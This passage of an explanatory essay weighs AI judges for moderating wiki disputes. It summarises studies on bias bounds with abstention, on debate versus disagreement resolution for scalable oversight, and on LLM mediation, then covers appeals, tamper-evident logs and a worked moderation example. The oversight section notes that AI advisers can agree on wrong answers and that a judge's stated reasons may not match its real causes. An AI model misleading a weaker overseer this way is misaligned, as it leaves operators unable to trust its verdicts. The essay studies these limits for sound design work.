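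The bound becomes useful when combined with abstention. If the operator sends every score within τ of the cut-off to a person, a change of the kind tested will rarely reverse an automatic ruling. In the example, if τ were 0.5, both versions of the comment would go to a person.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on 500 difficult chatbot questions. The adjusted rankings had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original ones. A high correlation means the method kept most of the original ranking, including any bias in it. The paper gives τ as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another, so it isn't clear how strict the test was.

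The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover accuracy. It applies only to the batch and the kinds of change they tested, and to unknown biases no larger than the ones they measured. A judge certified against formatting bias could still favour administrators, unless the tester had also checked it with names swapped.

### Looking for the point of disagreement

An operator could change the debaters' goal instead of correcting the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two AI advisers to find the truth together. In each of up to five turns, an adviser identified the "crux", the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, and then kept its answer or adopted the other one. A weaker model read the exchange and gave the final answer.

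The researchers used 620 expert-level multiple-choice cases where the advisers disagreed and exactly one of them was right. They averaged the results over two judges, two pairs of advisers and three sets of questions.

| Procedure | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

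Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the two answers. Disagreement resolution beat it in 10 of 12 comparisons. On average, though, an operator would have done slightly better by always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer. Disagreement resolution did beat that baseline for one of the two pairs.

The judge also did very little, since the advisers agreed in about 98% of cases and one judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. That judge's overall accuracy implies that both advisers agreed on a wrong answer in more than a third of the discussions, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". Joint resolution helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did about 3 to 4 percentage points better with debate.

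Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers are honest. Asking for the crux might help two editors who both want an accurate article. But Colin answers every objection with the same passage, so he would probably answer that question with it too.

### Mediation by a language model

A mediator helps people reach their own agreement and excludes nobody. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied mediation using role-played disputes between a buyer and a seller over a basketball jersey. GPT-4 rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10 after each exchange in 1,782 of these disputes. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in those that ended with one.

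The researchers then asked 106 people to compare GPT-4's intervention in a dispute with one by a human novice, without saying which was which. Of these people, 71 preferred GPT-4's and 35 preferred the novice's. They were only reading old disputes, so their preference doesn't show that GPT-4's intervention would have worked.

In a second study, novices mediated 98 live disputes. The parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Hale and colleagues also checked when GPT-4o would have intervened. Mediation failed in 11% of the disputes in the half where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, compared with 29% in the other half (p = .08).

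They take this as a sign that acting like the model helps. But in an easy dispute, the novice and the model may both have no reason to speak, so their timing matches perfectly and the parties settle anyway. No language model mediated a live dispute in either study. Hale and colleagues do cite *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which live groups debating divisive topics found common ground more often with an AI mediator than with a human one. On Wikipedia, though, even a good mediator could do little with an editor who refuses to compromise.

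### Reasons, appeals and logs

Every judge makes mistakes, so people need a way to find and reverse those mistakes. In Wikipedia's arbitration cases, a few arbitrators usually draft the decision and the Committee votes publicly on each part, so an outsider can see which finding supports a ban and which arbitrators disagreed.

An AI judge's explanation is less useful, because it may not match what caused the verdict. An operator should also publish the contribution, the rule, the edits cited as evidence, and the exact model and prompt, so that others can check them. Neumann and colleagues point out that some moderators prefer to keep prompts secret in case people use them to evade the rules. An operator with that worry could show the prompt only to independent auditors, though contributors would then have to trust the auditors.

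Appeals take time as well. In May 2025, the Committee's *Arbitration motion regarding procedures relating to requests for amendment* cut the word limit for explaining a requested change to a ruling from 1,000 to 500. The shorter limit saves arbitrators time but could make a complicated mistake harder to explain.

For an AI judge, the bigger danger is that someone will use an appeal to repeat the same arguments until the verdict changes. A person or a different model should hear the appeal and reach a verdict before seeing the first one. The appellant should have to identify an error or offer new evidence. An operator could still check a random sample of exclusions that nobody appealed, since newcomers may not know they can appeal.

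These procedures fail if the record can change, as Grokipedia's log did. A common protection is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then changes every later code, so anyone who saved the codes can detect the change. The operator must also log each contribution on arrival, or it could leave out awkward cases. A permanent log would preserve any home addresses or libel that people post, but the operator can hide such text from readers and keep its code, so that the rest of the log can still be checked.

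### One comment, step by step

Suppose Colin pastes the memoir passage for the thirty-first time, but adds, "The inquiry itself says three lorries over the weight limit were on the bridge, and the article never mentions them." Marta asks the site's AI judge to exclude the comment as repetition.

1. The system logs the comment and Marta's request before any judge sees them.
2. Software replaces the names with codes and folds the pasted passage into the earlier copies, which leaves one new sentence.
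3. A checker opens the inquiry's report and confirms that it mentions the three lorries. If nobody had digitised the report, this step would go to a person.
4. The content judge reads the new sentence without knowing who wrote it and finds it relevant. Marta gets 150 words to respond, and cites the calculation on page 212 that sound cables would have carried twice the lorries' weight.
5. The conduct judge sees three months of edits by "Editor 4", including the thirty earlier copies. It leans towards excluding the whole comment but is only 70% confident, and the operator's cut-off is 90%, so it abstains.
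6. A volunteer reviews the record. She keeps the new sentence, leaves the passage folded away and limits Colin to one new comment a week in this discussion.
7. The site publishes her reasons with links to the edits. Colin may appeal once, in up to 500 words, to somebody who hasn't seen her decision.

Nobody has tested this combination, and it could still fail. If Colin had asked a friend to post the passage, the conduct judge would have seen two people with short, harmless records. The source checker and both judges might also share a weakness if they run on the same model.

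A single judge with a single prompt could easily have excluded the whole comment, including the only new evidence Colin had offered in months. Keeping the sentence with that evidence took several calls to a language model and perhaps ten minutes of a volunteer's time. A busy site could do this only for comments that somebody asks to exclude, and it would need to limit how often Marta can ask.
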